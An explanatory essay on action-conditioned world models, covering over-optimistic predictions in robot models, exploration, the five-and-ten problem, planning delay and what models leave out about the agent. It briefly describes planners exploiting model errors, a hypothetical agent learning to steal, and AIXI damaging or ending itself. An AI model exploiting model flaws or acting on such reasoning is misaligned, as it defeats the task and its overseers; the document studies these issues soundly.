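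*MiraBench* assumes that the altered actions fail. Xu and colleagues tested this by running the same kinds of altered actions, at several strengths, in simulated robot tasks. Of 1,680 altered sequences, 1,196 still succeeded. Some of the optimism that *MiraBench* measured may therefore have been justified, depending on how strong its alterations were.

The bias remains when only verified failures are counted. Xu and colleagues examined the values that Cosmos Policy, the robot planner built on a large video model, predicted for the other 484 sequences. The value is supposed to be high for actions that lead to success, but it was above 0.5 for 79% of the failing sequences, and its average was nearly the same for failures (0.601) as for successes (0.603).

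Another test used a video model and a real robot arm. The model was trained on successful demonstrations of a cup task, then predicted what would happen in 71 failed attempts. For 65 of them, its prediction was closer to an image of success than to one of failure. This measure somewhat overstates how often the model predicts success. In a smaller test, 13 of 15 predictions counted as successes by this measure, while human raters counted eight.

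*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with recordings of real robots and human hands carrying out the same actions. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings failed. On one robot, five models met between 51% and 73% of the criteria for the correct physical outcome in the first 30 seconds, and between 33% and 60% over whole episodes of about two minutes. The best model scored 97 out of 100 for following the movements of the robot's arms, so a model can predict the arms' movements accurately and still get the object wrong. These scores combine successful and failed attempts, so they don't show how many errors were too optimistic.

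Such errors matter when engineers use a world model to decide which policy to put on a robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested 240 action sequences from four policies in simulated two-armed tasks. A line fitted to the baseline model's results would predict a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always fails, and the overestimates were clearest for the weakest policies. *WorldFailBench* (2026) used pairs of similar scenes in which a policy succeeds less often in the second. Seven models understated the drop in 95.2% of their responses. These pairs differed in the scene, so the models' overestimates of success are not limited to unusual actions.

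In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks and traced such errors to combinations of state and action that are rare in the data. They conclude that hallucination is inherently a problem of data coverage. This fits the robot results well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Doom model stopped producing fireballs at low temperature even though it could produce them at higher temperatures.

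### Exploring where the predictions disagree

The direct remedy is to try the missing actions and record what happens. *World Models* suggests rewarding the controller for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. But the agent may then keep returning to things that remain unpredictable however much data it collects, such as static on a television screen.

Disagreement between several networks is a better guide. If they learn from the same data, they come to agree where data are plentiful, even about the average of a random outcome. Where data are scarce, they can differ. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, added five small networks to DreamerV3 and measured how much their predictions varied. They then trained the actor on

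imagined reward + w × disagreement

where w sets the strength of the bonus for exploring. They also used the disagreement as a filter. A step gets a flag if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that depth in the rollout, and training discards any rollout in which at least a quarter of the steps have flags. Comparing each step with others at the same depth matters because disagreement normally rises along a rollout, and a single threshold would treat every late step as suspect.

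In a motorway driving simulator, the average distance driven rose from 391 to 502 metres. The bonus and the filter each beat plain DreamerV3 in this test, and the combination did best. The measured intensity of crashes also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064. On six simulated control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608. Liu and colleagues chose several of these tasks because DreamerV3 was weak on them, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

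Hansen and Wang likewise use signals that predict hallucination as a reward for exploring. They adapted their model to entirely new environments with as few as 50 real runs.

### Penalties, random variation and short rollouts

An agent that has to learn from a fixed set of recordings can't explore. Its designer can reverse the sign and subtract the disagreement:

imagined reward − λ × disagreement

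A large λ keeps the planner close to the recorded actions, which makes the planner more cautious but doesn't make the model more accurate. Xu and colleagues give an example of caution without accuracy. On one set of longer tasks, Cosmos Policy assigned a value above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but also to fewer than 1% of successful ones. Measuring disagreement between networks also misses errors they share, such as a wrong answer they all learned from the same confounded records.

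Another approach is to vary the model so that a controller can't rely on any particular mistake. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting does this by making outcomes more random. In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) varied the network by switching off randomly chosen units at each imagined step. A single round of training in the car-racing game can include more than a million variants of the model, since each of 64 controllers gets 16 runs of up to 1,000 steps. Wellmer and Kwok report that controllers trained this way transferred better to the actual games than those trained with earlier methods.

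Short rollouts limit accumulating errors and also keep imagined states closer to recorded ones. In *WorldOracle*, accuracy drops over longer episodes, which is a reason to prefer short rollouts, although Duan and colleagues did not test them as a remedy. Short rollouts can't help if the first action is not covered by the recorded data. For example, a model that predicts a firm grip when the action is a weak one makes that mistake as soon as the gripper touches the cup.

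### Retraining on the planner's own actions

If a planner exploits a mistake in the model, running its plan in the real environment produces the data needed to correct that mistake. The controller that made fireballs vanish in the learned model of Doom would have been hit in the real game, and the recording would have provided training data on what those movements lead to. *World Models* proposes collecting data with the current controller, retraining the model and the controller, and repeating the process for harder tasks. Dreamer and MuZero routinely use a similar loop. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) applies the idea to a robot policy and a video model. Its sample videos show the model generating failures in response to wrong actions, but these are selected examples and don't establish how often it predicts failures correctly.

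Xu and colleagues found that a model learns much more from some failures than from others. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration and alters the actions from a chosen point on. A simulator or a real robot carries out the altered sequence, and the model trains on the result, whether it failed or succeeded. To compare this with ordinary retraining, they trained one version of Cosmos Policy on 140 failures from fresh runs of a policy and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, keeping everything else they could the same. The average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.014 with the policy's own failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations.

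A likely reason is that an altered demonstration shares its starting point with a successful one, so the model can't predict both outcomes from the scene alone and has to use the action. Xu and colleagues add that the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared starting point may not be the only cause.

With the full training set, the share of failing sequences valued above 0.5 fell from 80% to 30%, and averaged 38% over four training runs. The chance that a random success got a higher value than a random failure rose from 0.50 to 0.74. On the real arm, failures with success-like predictions fell from 27 to 10 out of 30. *DreamTrue* also trains on altered actions, and its average error in estimating policies' success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

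These gains came with drawbacks. The share of successful sequences that Cosmos Policy wrongly valued as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In a kitchen simulator, brief training on failed grasps cut success at opening drawers from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, though longer training brought it back to 26. Using the repaired model to choose the best of several proposed actions gave no statistically clear benefit. Someone also has to carry out the failing actions, which is a problem if they break things.

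Retraining on the planner's own actions is best at correcting overly optimistic predictions, because the planner tries the overrated action and records the worse-than-predicted result. If the model underrates an action, the planner avoids it, so without deliberate exploration the low estimate may never be tested.

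## Does a free action input avoid the five-and-ten problem?

An agent can also underrate an action even when it has all the relevant information. In the five-and-ten problem, a standard puzzle about embedded agents, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Although it knows its own program and the rules of the situation, it can prove that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and therefore take the five. A planner whose world model takes the action as a free input avoids this problem because the model contains no fact about which bill the agent will take. But this works only because the model's designer decided in advance what "taking the other bill" means.

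LessWrong's *5 and 10* gives an informal version of the problem. The agent knows that it always goes for more money, so it reasons that if it takes the five, the five must be worth more than the ten. It concludes that it should take the five. This argument is easy to dismiss because a ten is obviously worth more, but the formal version is harder to dismiss because every step in it is valid.

### How the agent proves that the ten is worthless

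Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, A and U, each of which can refer to the other's code. The world program returns the value of whichever bill the agent takes:

U = A()

The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form

"if A() = 5, then U = x, and if A() = 10, then U = y"

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect the search to fail, but consider this statement, called P:

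"if A() = 5, then U = 5, and if A() = 10, then U = 0"

The second half looks false. In formal logic, however, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. When X is false, the whole conditional counts as true, whatever Y is. The agent can therefore reason as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The search will find it, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the five.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
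3. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "A() = 10" is false and the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns proof systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. This is surprising because the quoted statement seems to say only that proofs are reliable, which one might expect a good system to accept for every P. Here, the first four steps use only the two programs, so the agent can prove the statement in step 4. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the corresponding P.

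Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. It contains no error, and P is true once the agent has taken the five. The agent can also prove "If A() = 10, then U = 10", which is true as well. The two conditionals don't contradict each other, because the agent never takes the ten. More thinking time doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the spurious proof.

This agent is biased, because it takes the ten by default and acts only on proofs that favour the five. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds about both bills would take the ten, since the genuine proof is very short. But the genuine proof isn't always the shortest. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev considers a world program that must finish a long calculation before paying out the ten. The genuine proof has to follow that calculation, while the spurious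 proof can skip it, because it relies on the agent never taking the ten. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might make the right choice for the same spurious reason.

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that looks only for an action that provably earns at least 7 avoids the problem, because it needs a true statement only about the action it takes. The problem returns if the agent has a fallback action and switches whenever it can prove that another action is better. It can then prove that if it takes the fallback, it earns little. It therefore switches, which makes that conditional vacuously true.

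Another repair is to make the agent defy such proofs. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent can avoid spurious proofs only if it is willing to do the opposite of what a proof predicts. If the agent would respond to a proof that it will take the five by taking the ten, a sound proof system can't contain that proof. "A() = 10" is then no longer provably false, so the argument for P fails.

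### Why the proof fails with a free input

In U = A(), the payoff is a single number. Once the agent's program is fixed, U is either 5 or 10, and there is no second value for the bill the agent leaves behind. An action-conditioned model replaces the agent's program with a variable:

U(a) = a

With the action as a free input, U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10. A planner computes both values and picks the ten. U(5) is still 5 after that choice, because a function returns one particular value for each input, whereas a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. The spurious proof can't be constructed either, because it depends on reasoning about what the agent will do, and the function contains no A() to reason about.

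Current world models work the same way. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) takes candidate action sequences from random sampling, a policy, a planner or stored experience. It rolls them all out with the same equation, which has no term for where a sequence came from or how likely the agent is to follow it.

Replacing A() with a is easy here because the agent appears once in the world program, under its own name. A physical description of a robot in a room contains only moving parts and electrical signals, none of them labeled "agent". Someone has to decide which part to replace with a variable and what to hold fixed when that variable changes. Demski and Garrabrant describe the result as a universe "with a hole for the agent" and say that making the hole is most of the work. The designer of an action-conditioned model does this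 by hand. The designer therefore stipulates the model's prediction of what would happen if the agent took the five, rather than deriving it from a description of a world that contains the agent.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) states the stipulation in words. It uses a language model to simulate the environment for another AI agent, with a prompt that begins "You are the environment" and adds that the model is not the agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same kind of division inside language-model agents, where engineers attach a text predictor to separate software that connects it to tools. The paper lists easier governance among the benefits of this division.

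The free input avoids the problem by using a different kind of "if" from the one in logic. This partly supports the objection that the whole puzzle comes from using logic's "if" for a question about what would happen. But an embedded agent would still need some way to work out the right function for itself, and the objection doesn't provide one.

### A low estimate that the agent never tests

A learning agent can also keep taking the five, for a simpler reason. Suppose it estimates the value of each bill by averaging the payoffs it has received from that bill, with an estimate of 0 for any bill it has never taken. If it happens to take the five first, its estimates are then 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. A greedy agent, which always picks the action with the highest estimate, will keep taking the five forever, because it never tries the ten and so never corrects that estimate.

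A free action input doesn't prevent an agent from wrongly preferring the five, since an untrained network may predict 0 for the ten. Exploration can correct this estimate. Once the agent takes the ten and gets 10, it prefers the ten from then on. If it picks a bill at random in 1% of its choices, it has a 0.5% chance of taking the ten each time, so it needs 200 choices on average to correct the estimate. Afterwards, it still takes the five in one of every 200 choices on average, which costs it an average of 2.5 cents per choice.

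*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) constructs a more sophisticated agent that makes the same mistake. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simulated traders bet on them. The agent takes the bill with the higher expected payoff according to this market. One trader, who starts with most of the money, bets that the payoff would be 0 if the agent took the ten. The bet pushes the market's estimate for the ten down to about 0, so the agent takes the five. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the ten, so it is void, and the trader gets the money back and can repeat the bet in the next round. Garrabrant's repair makes the agent take any action whose probability in the market is too low, so that the trader sometimes loses.

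Garrabrant regards the spurious proof as another form of this problem, and in both cases the agent's low estimate of the ten persists because the agent doesn't take it. But a single observation corrects the greedy learner's false belief about the ten, while the proof-searching agent already knows that the world program pays 10 for it and would learn nothing new from observing the payoff. Defying proofs helps the proof-searching agent because it changes the agent's program, so that "the agent takes the ten" is no longer provably false.

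### Exploring an action and choosing it can have different results

Exploration has to be deliberate, because a malfunction that makes an agent take an action it would normally avoid can also affect the outcome. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. The probability of going right is then above zero, so p(outcome | right) is well defined, but it describes what happens to a damaged agent. If the agent goes left only because of this estimate, it has reasoned badly. The damage is a confounder, and a model with a free input would make the same mistake if it learned from this agent's records.

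Random exploration removes this confounder, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that it can still give the wrong answer. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's program and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A rare random theft may go well for the agent, because the interviewer can't predict it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. If the agent learns from this to steal on purpose, its program changes and the interviewer won't trust it. Exploration correctly measured the result of an unpredictable theft, but that result doesn't apply once the interviewer can tell from the program that the agent will steal.

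Predictable exploration doesn't solve this, because an agent that can tell when it is about to explore can treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices.

Garrabrant gives a version with numbers. The agent's payoff is

U = (A + 100 × p(A = 5)) / 1000

where A is the bill it takes and p(A = 5) is its own market's probability that it will take the five. In any single round, the prediction stays the same whichever bill the agent takes, so taking the ten is better by 0.005. Exploration shows exactly this, and the agent learns to take the ten almost every time. It then earns about 0.01 per round. If it almost always took the five, it would earn about 0.105. The example is close to Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing in front of an accurate predictor.

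Exploration is also dangerous, as Garrabrant points out, because an agent that makes many decisions and occasionally picks a random action will eventually pick a disastrous one.

### When the problem can return

The free input avoids the spurious proof because the model contains no information about which action the agent will take. The problem can return if a designer adds that information.

A joint model, which predicts both actions and observations, loses the free action input. If it assigns probability 1 to the agent taking the five, the expected payoff of taking the ten is undefined, as it is for any action with zero probability. An engineer can restore the free input by setting the action by hand, but an agent that uses the model to reason about its own choice has no engineer to do this. Current agents built on foundation models may be closer to this situation than Dreamer or MuZero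 because, as Meulemans and colleagues note, they use one model to predict both actions and observations.

The problem can also arise if the action is a free input but the history includes the agent's plan. Suppose the history contains the sentence "I will take the five, because it is worth more", and a planner then queries the model about taking the ten. If most plans in the training data were sensible, the model may have learned that agents announce the better option, and so predict a low payoff for the ten. The planner would then keep its plan because of a prediction that the plan itself caused. With labelled banknotes, the model would have enough other evidence to predict correctly, but the plan could matter more where payoffs are hard to judge.

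Giving the model the agent's program creates a similar conflict. The model may be able to work out from the program that the agent will take the five. If the planner then inputs the action of taking the ten, the most reasonable explanation may be a malfunction, and the model may predict what a malfunctioning agent would get. A small network is unlikely to make this inference, but a language model used as a world model could.

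Some language-model agents already have part of this arrangement. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate desktop software. A policy proposes three actions, and a judge picks one. Both use the same language model, and the judge reads the policy's reasoning from up to five recent steps, which may indicate what the agent intends to do next. This could bias the comparison, although most of the errors Nguyen and colleagues identified were of another kind.

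### Planning well without a solution

A natural reply is that existing systems plan well even though nobody has solved the five-and-ten problem. MuZero plays Go at a superhuman level, and Dreamer 4 has found diamonds in Minecraft. Both use counterfactuals that their designers stipulated.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support this reply in a practical setting. In one condition, they gave the judge perfect counterfactuals. They saved the state of the virtual machine that hosted the environment, carried out each proposed action, took real screenshots of the results, and reset the machine. The screenshots made almost no difference when the agents also had a tutorial for the task. With one mid-sized model and up to 50 steps per task, the success rate was 57.4% without the screenshots and between 57.5% and 58.0% with them. The main weakness was that the judge often failed to recognise progress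 or a finished task, even when it was shown the real outcome.

*General agents need world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. But such a model is the function U(a), which already leaves out the agent, so the theorem doesn't explain how an agent could find that function starting from U = A().

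Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that nobody can yet say what makes a counterfactual about one's own action correct, even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum. They don't predict that planners like MuZero will take the five, and they say they aren't worried about intelligent machines getting into trouble by inferring their own actions. People pick the larger sum easily. Someone who is sure to take the ten may think "I'd have to be blind" when asked about taking the five, which is an odd prediction, but they still take the ten. The success of present planners shows that a stipulated function is good enough for Go, Minecraft and many other tasks where the outcome depends on the agent only through its actions. It is much weaker evidence about situations where other people or machines can read the agent's program, as the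 interviewer can in the security guard example.

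## Which facts about the agent does the model leave out?

An action-conditioned world model leaves out the policy that picks each action, the effect of future training on that policy, the time the agent needs to choose, and the machine that runs the whole system. It can still predict where the agent's body will be and what the agent will remember, and some systems add a rough prediction of what the agent will do.

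### What the model includes

Information about the agent's body enters the model through the observations. The corridor model, for example, computes the robot's position. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3's world model five images of a four-legged robot and a list of its later actions, and the model predicted the next 45 frames of the robot moving. Genie's frames show the player's character, and MuZero's hidden state reflects the player's own pieces. The model leaves out facts about the body that no sensor registers, such as the temperature of a motor, until an engineer adds a sensor.

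DreamerV3's actor has no memory outside the latent state, so a rollout that predicts a later state also predicts everything the actor will remember at that point. The same is true of the controller in *World Models*. But a person playing inside Genie has their own memory, which the model has no access to.

Predictions of future conduct come from networks that read the latent state, such as MuZero's prediction function and DreamerV3's value network. The value network carries more weight than the short rollouts might suggest. DreamerV3 multiplies a reward by 0.997 for every step of delay, so if rewards arrive evenly, the first 16 steps account for

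1 − 0.997¹⁶ ≈ 0.047

or about 5% of the total. The other 95% comes from the value network, which assumes that the agent will go on acting as it does now.

### The reasons for an action

Dreamer's transition model takes the action as input, but not the actor's weights. One robot may drive right because its program alternates between directions, and another because it is looking for a charger. The model makes the same prediction for both if their histories and actions are the same.

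This does no harm if the policy affects the outcome only through the action. AIXI's mathematical framework guarantees this by definition. As *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) explains, the environment's response may depend on the past and on AIXI's decision, but not on AIXI's policy or on how certain AIXI was of making that decision. Expected reward is then a simple weighted average. If "right" pays 1 and "left" pays 0.4, a policy that picks "right" with probability q earns

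q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.4

The payoffs don't depend on q, so a planner can compute them once and use them to compare every policy. This no longer holds if the world reacts to the policy itself.

The reasons for an action also matter when they are evidence about something missing from the model's input, as with the doctors who discharge healthy patients. Giving the model the same inputs as the policy is enough to fix that problem. Giving it the policy's weights would be a much larger change, because it would add thousands or millions of numbers to the input and require training data from many policies. If the same actions led to the same results under all those policies, the network would learn to ignore the weights.

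### Learning that has not happened yet

The actor's weights stay fixed during an imagined rollout, although training will change them soon afterwards. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every cup it delivers and -1 for every cup it drops. It now drops half of them, so carrying a cup earns 0 on average, while sweeping the floor earns 0.1. After a week of practice, the robot would drop only one cup in ten, and carrying would earn 0.8. But in every rollout the imagined robot keeps dropping half its cups, however many it carries. The real robot may therefore choose to sweep and never get the practice.

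DreamerV3 reduces this risk with a small bonus for varied actions, which Hafner and colleagues kept at the same strength in all of their 150-plus tasks. The bonus encourages the robot to pick up a cup now and then, but it doesn't estimate the value of the practice. AIXI does account for one kind of future learning, because its plans include how new percepts would change its beliefs about the environment. Demski and Garrabrant note that it may explore to gain information that could increase its later rewards. AIXI has no skills to practise, since by definition it already computes the best action for any set of beliefs.

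Leaving out changes to the actor hardly matters over 16 imagined steps, because the actor changes very little in that time. It affects the long-range estimates more. These improve as the value network retrains on the newer actor, and the error shrinks once the policy has nearly stopped improving.

A full repair would put the learner's weights into the state and its training algorithm into the transition rule. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes something close to this on a small scale. Its agent imagines a sequence of steps with two copies of a predictor, one that keeps learning during the rollout and one that stays frozen. The policy's objective is the difference between their errors:

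Σ (frozen copy's error² − learning copy's error²)

The imagined future thus includes the predictor's improvement, though the policy's weights still don't change within a rollout. In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. A policy network made only of linear layers kept the objective high, but one with ordinary nonlinear units did not. It is unclear from this whether the method would work for a robot with a camera.

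### The time it takes to choose

MuZero's dynamics function doesn't account for what happens while MuZero is searching. Nothing happens in Go during the search, and a simulated game can be paused, but the physical world keeps changing. V-JEPA 2's planner takes 16 seconds per action, so a ball rolling at 10 centimetres per second would travel 1.6 metres before the robot arm moved.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways for an agent and its environment to take a step:

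turn-based: p(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

real-time: p(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s, a)

In the turn-based version, the agent sees the state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to s′ in response. In the real-time version, the environment is already carrying out action a while the agent picks the next action, a′, which takes effect only once the environment has reached s′. The agent therefore needs to know both s and the pending action a.

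Ramstedt and Pal prove that a real-time problem is equivalent to a turn-based one whose state includes the pending action. This is the same as delaying each action by one step. Adding the pending action to the state therefore accounts for the time the agent takes to decide, as long as that is always one step.

A ball moving along a row of numbered squares illustrates the effect of the delay. At each time step, it moves one square right with probability 0.8 or left with probability 0.2. A gripper can close on any square. The ball is on square 5, and the planner needs one time step to decide. If its model ignores that step, the planner will aim at square 5 and always miss, because the ball will be on square 4 or 6. If the planner first uses the model to roll the ball forward, it will aim at square 6 and succeed 80% of the time. If deciding takes two steps, the best target is square 7, and the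 success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024), a theorem gives the general pattern. In the worst case, the loss per decision due to delay grows at least in proportion to

1 − pⁿ

where n is the number of steps that pass during the computation. The number p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. For the ball, p is 0.8, so the expression is 0.2 for a one-step search and 0.36 for a two-step search. In a deterministic world, p is 1 and the delay costs nothing, because the planner can work out where everything will be.

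A slow agent can also lose reward by having no new action ready. Riemer and colleagues remove this second loss by running several copies of the network with staggered starts. If the network takes three steps to compute an action, three copies can supply one at every step, although each action is based on an observation three steps old. This let them use networks orders of magnitude larger in real-time versions of Game Boy games such as Tetris.

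Enlarging the state doesn't guarantee good results with an existing algorithm. Soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns without a world model, did worse in Ramstedt and Pal's real-time environments than in the original turn-based versions. They attribute this to the algorithm having to learn from data how the pending action takes effect, which the designer already knows. Their own algorithm, which has this knowledge built in, beat soft actor-critic in both settings.

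### Choosing how long to plan

The delay can vary between decisions. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose how long a planner similar to AlphaZero should search before each move. The planner itself did not change during this training. In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris, the network could choose one to four frames of search. A fast policy, which needs about two milliseconds per action, kept playing during the search. The search simulated these actions, so it planned for the situation in which its own move would be played.

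In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but thinking uses up the player's clock. The scores for these two games are average results against opponents, and those for the other games are game scores.

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Learned planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Real-time Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
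| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, the planner ran 32 simulations per frame on average whatever the network chose, so the gains came from better timing and not from more computation. The best fixed setting in Snake was the shortest, so always planning longer made the agent worse. In Pac-Man, the learned policy reacted quickly when a ghost was close and planned further ahead when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reserved long searches for crowded boards.

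Muppidi and colleagues then ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, so the game kept running during the search. At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. The slowest of the three processor types missed its deadlines at the highest frame rates.

All these planners searched with a perfect simulator of the game. Muppidi and colleagues leave learned models such as MuZero's to future work. A learned model would also have to predict how the game changes during the search, and its errors over those frames would affect every plan.

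### The action carried out

The action a policy selects can differ from the one that reaches the environment, for example because of a faulty motor or exploration noise. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) treats the two as separate quantities. What a world model learns depends on which of the two is recorded in its data.

If the data contain the robot's commands, the model learns the average result of each command, including failures. This is harmless as long as failures stay as frequent as they were in the data. If the data contain the movements instead, the planner needs a separate estimate of how often a command produces the intended movement. With both in the data, a model can learn how commands lead to movements and how movements lead to results.

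### The end of an episode and the end of the agent

DreamerV3's continuation signal, c, is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. In simplified form, the return from a state is

reward + 0.997 × c × later return

If c is 0, no later reward counts. In a game where lava ends the episode, the model can learn from past falls that no reward comes after falling in. Similarly, the recurrent network in *World Models* predicts the player's death in Doom.

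The signal covers whatever the game records as an ending. It doesn't cover damage to the computer that runs Dreamer. This is right for a simulated character, which can die in lava without harming that computer. A robot that carries its own computer is different, because a fall could destroy both. An engineer could partly fix this by recording every computer failure as an ending, so that the model learns which situations lead to one. But a fall might instead corrupt some of the actor's weights and leave the robot running. The signal would then stay at 1, and the imagined rollout would continue with an undamaged actor.

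### The anvil problem

AIXI has the same gap, even though it has unlimited computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", as *Anvil Problem*, a short reference article, quotes him. The reason lies in how AIXI calculates the value of a situation:

value(history) = max over actions of Σ p(percept | history, action) × [reward + value(longer history)]

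The value of the longer history contains another "max", and so on up to the planning horizon. AIXI therefore assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step, whatever has happened in the meantime. Its hypotheses can include environments in which the anvil makes AIXI's actions useless, but not ones in which the anvil changes how AIXI chooses them.

AIXI does have a counterpart to Dreamer's continuation signal. In its environment models, the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that no further percepts arrive:

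probability of death = 1 − Σ p(percept | history, action)

An agent of this kind provably behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Whether it avoids or seeks death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death, because 0 is the best it can get. Dreamer's formula has the same property. If every step gives a reward of -1, ending the episode is better than continuing.

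Having a way to represent death does not mean that AIXI will estimate the risk correctly. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely. One is safe, and the other kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step but otherwise looks the same. After 20 steps, the agent is either dead or has evidence for the safe environment. If it survives, the odds of the risky environment against the safe one are

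0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

That gives the risky environment a probability of about 0.11, so the agent estimates its chance of dying at the next step as about 1%. If the environment is in fact risky, the true chance is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that even in a risky environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it follows tends to zero. AIXI can still believe that jumping off a cliff is fatal if it never jumps, because surviving elsewhere is no evidence about the cliff.

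Dreamer avoids this bias for its game character because the records include the games in which the character died. The bias could still arise for failures of the computer itself if a crash also destroys the record of what led to it.

### Whether more data would solve the anvil problem

Even if AIXI could observe its own hardware, it would have no hypothesis in which damage to that hardware changes its memories or later choices. *The Problem with AIXI* considers a scanner that reports the state of each transistor, and AIXI could learn to predict its readings very well without gaining such a hypothesis.

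Another proposal is to train AIXI with small penalties for approaching danger. The essay argues that a series of small penalties near a cliff doesn't rule out a large reward at the bottom. Adding an explicit "death" symbol has a similar weakness. AIXI gives more weight to simpler explanations, and for any explanation in which the usual percepts suddenly give way to endless "death", there is a simpler one in which they continue.

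Several commenters on the essay doubt that this matters in practice. One had discussed the problem with Hutter and understood him to think that AIXI would learn about its hardware by using its own camera to watch itself act. Another imagines an AIXI that runs on machines in several places. After losing one machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act there, and it could draw conclusions about the others. A third points out that small children also need adults to keep them from fatal mistakes.

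These replies make it plausible that AIXI could learn to avoid many dangers, particularly if it has survived milder versions of them, but they don't give it a hypothesis in which its own reasoning changes. *Anvil Problem* mentions another possible patch, which redefines what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. The agent would recalculate its intended actions and compare them with what it saw itself do. Harmless tampering with its hardware could then teach it that physical events can interfere with its actions.

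### A model smaller than its world

The computer that runs a world model is also part of the world. It uses electricity, gives off heat and has limited memory. Suppose the corridor robot plans with a long search that drains its battery. If the battery level is observed, the model can predict that it will fall, but the model has no input for the amount of searching that caused the fall. Adding the number of simulations as an input would fix this omission.

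A world model can't include every fact, whatever inputs it has. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and so can't store an exact model of it. This undermines the usual account of learning, in which an agent starts with a list of possible worlds and rules out those that its observations contradict, because an embedded agent can't store a complete description of even one of those worlds.

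*The World Is Bigger!* proves a related limit for an agent that is a finite patch of a larger computation, such as a group of cells in Conway's Game of Life. The patch has a finite number of internal states, so it can't carry out some sequences of inputs and outputs. For example, a robot with three bits of memory has eight internal states. If its sensor always gives the same reading, it can't follow a fixed program that drives right exactly nine times and then turns left, because it would need a different state for each of the ten steps.

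Unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem either. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of these environments. Meulemans and colleagues note that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among those the first one considers, so proofs that assume it is no longer apply.

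For many tasks, including Go, an incomplete model is enough. A larger network can include more of what matters, but some errors don't come from limited capacity. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping an unfinished road who knows that the builders will read the map and build the road somewhere else, so the map will be wrong however detailed it is.

### The facts in each system

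| Fact about the agent | World Models | Dreamer | MuZero | Genie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body or game character | In the frame codes | In the latent state | In the hidden state, as far as it affects rewards or moves | In the frames |
| Memory | The controller reads the model's memory | The actor reads the model's state | The search starts from the hidden state | Left out; the user remembers separately |
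| Future conduct | Left out, except in a proposed variant | In the actor and value network | In the policy and value outputs | Left out; the user supplies each action |
| Reasons for the action | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Future learning | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
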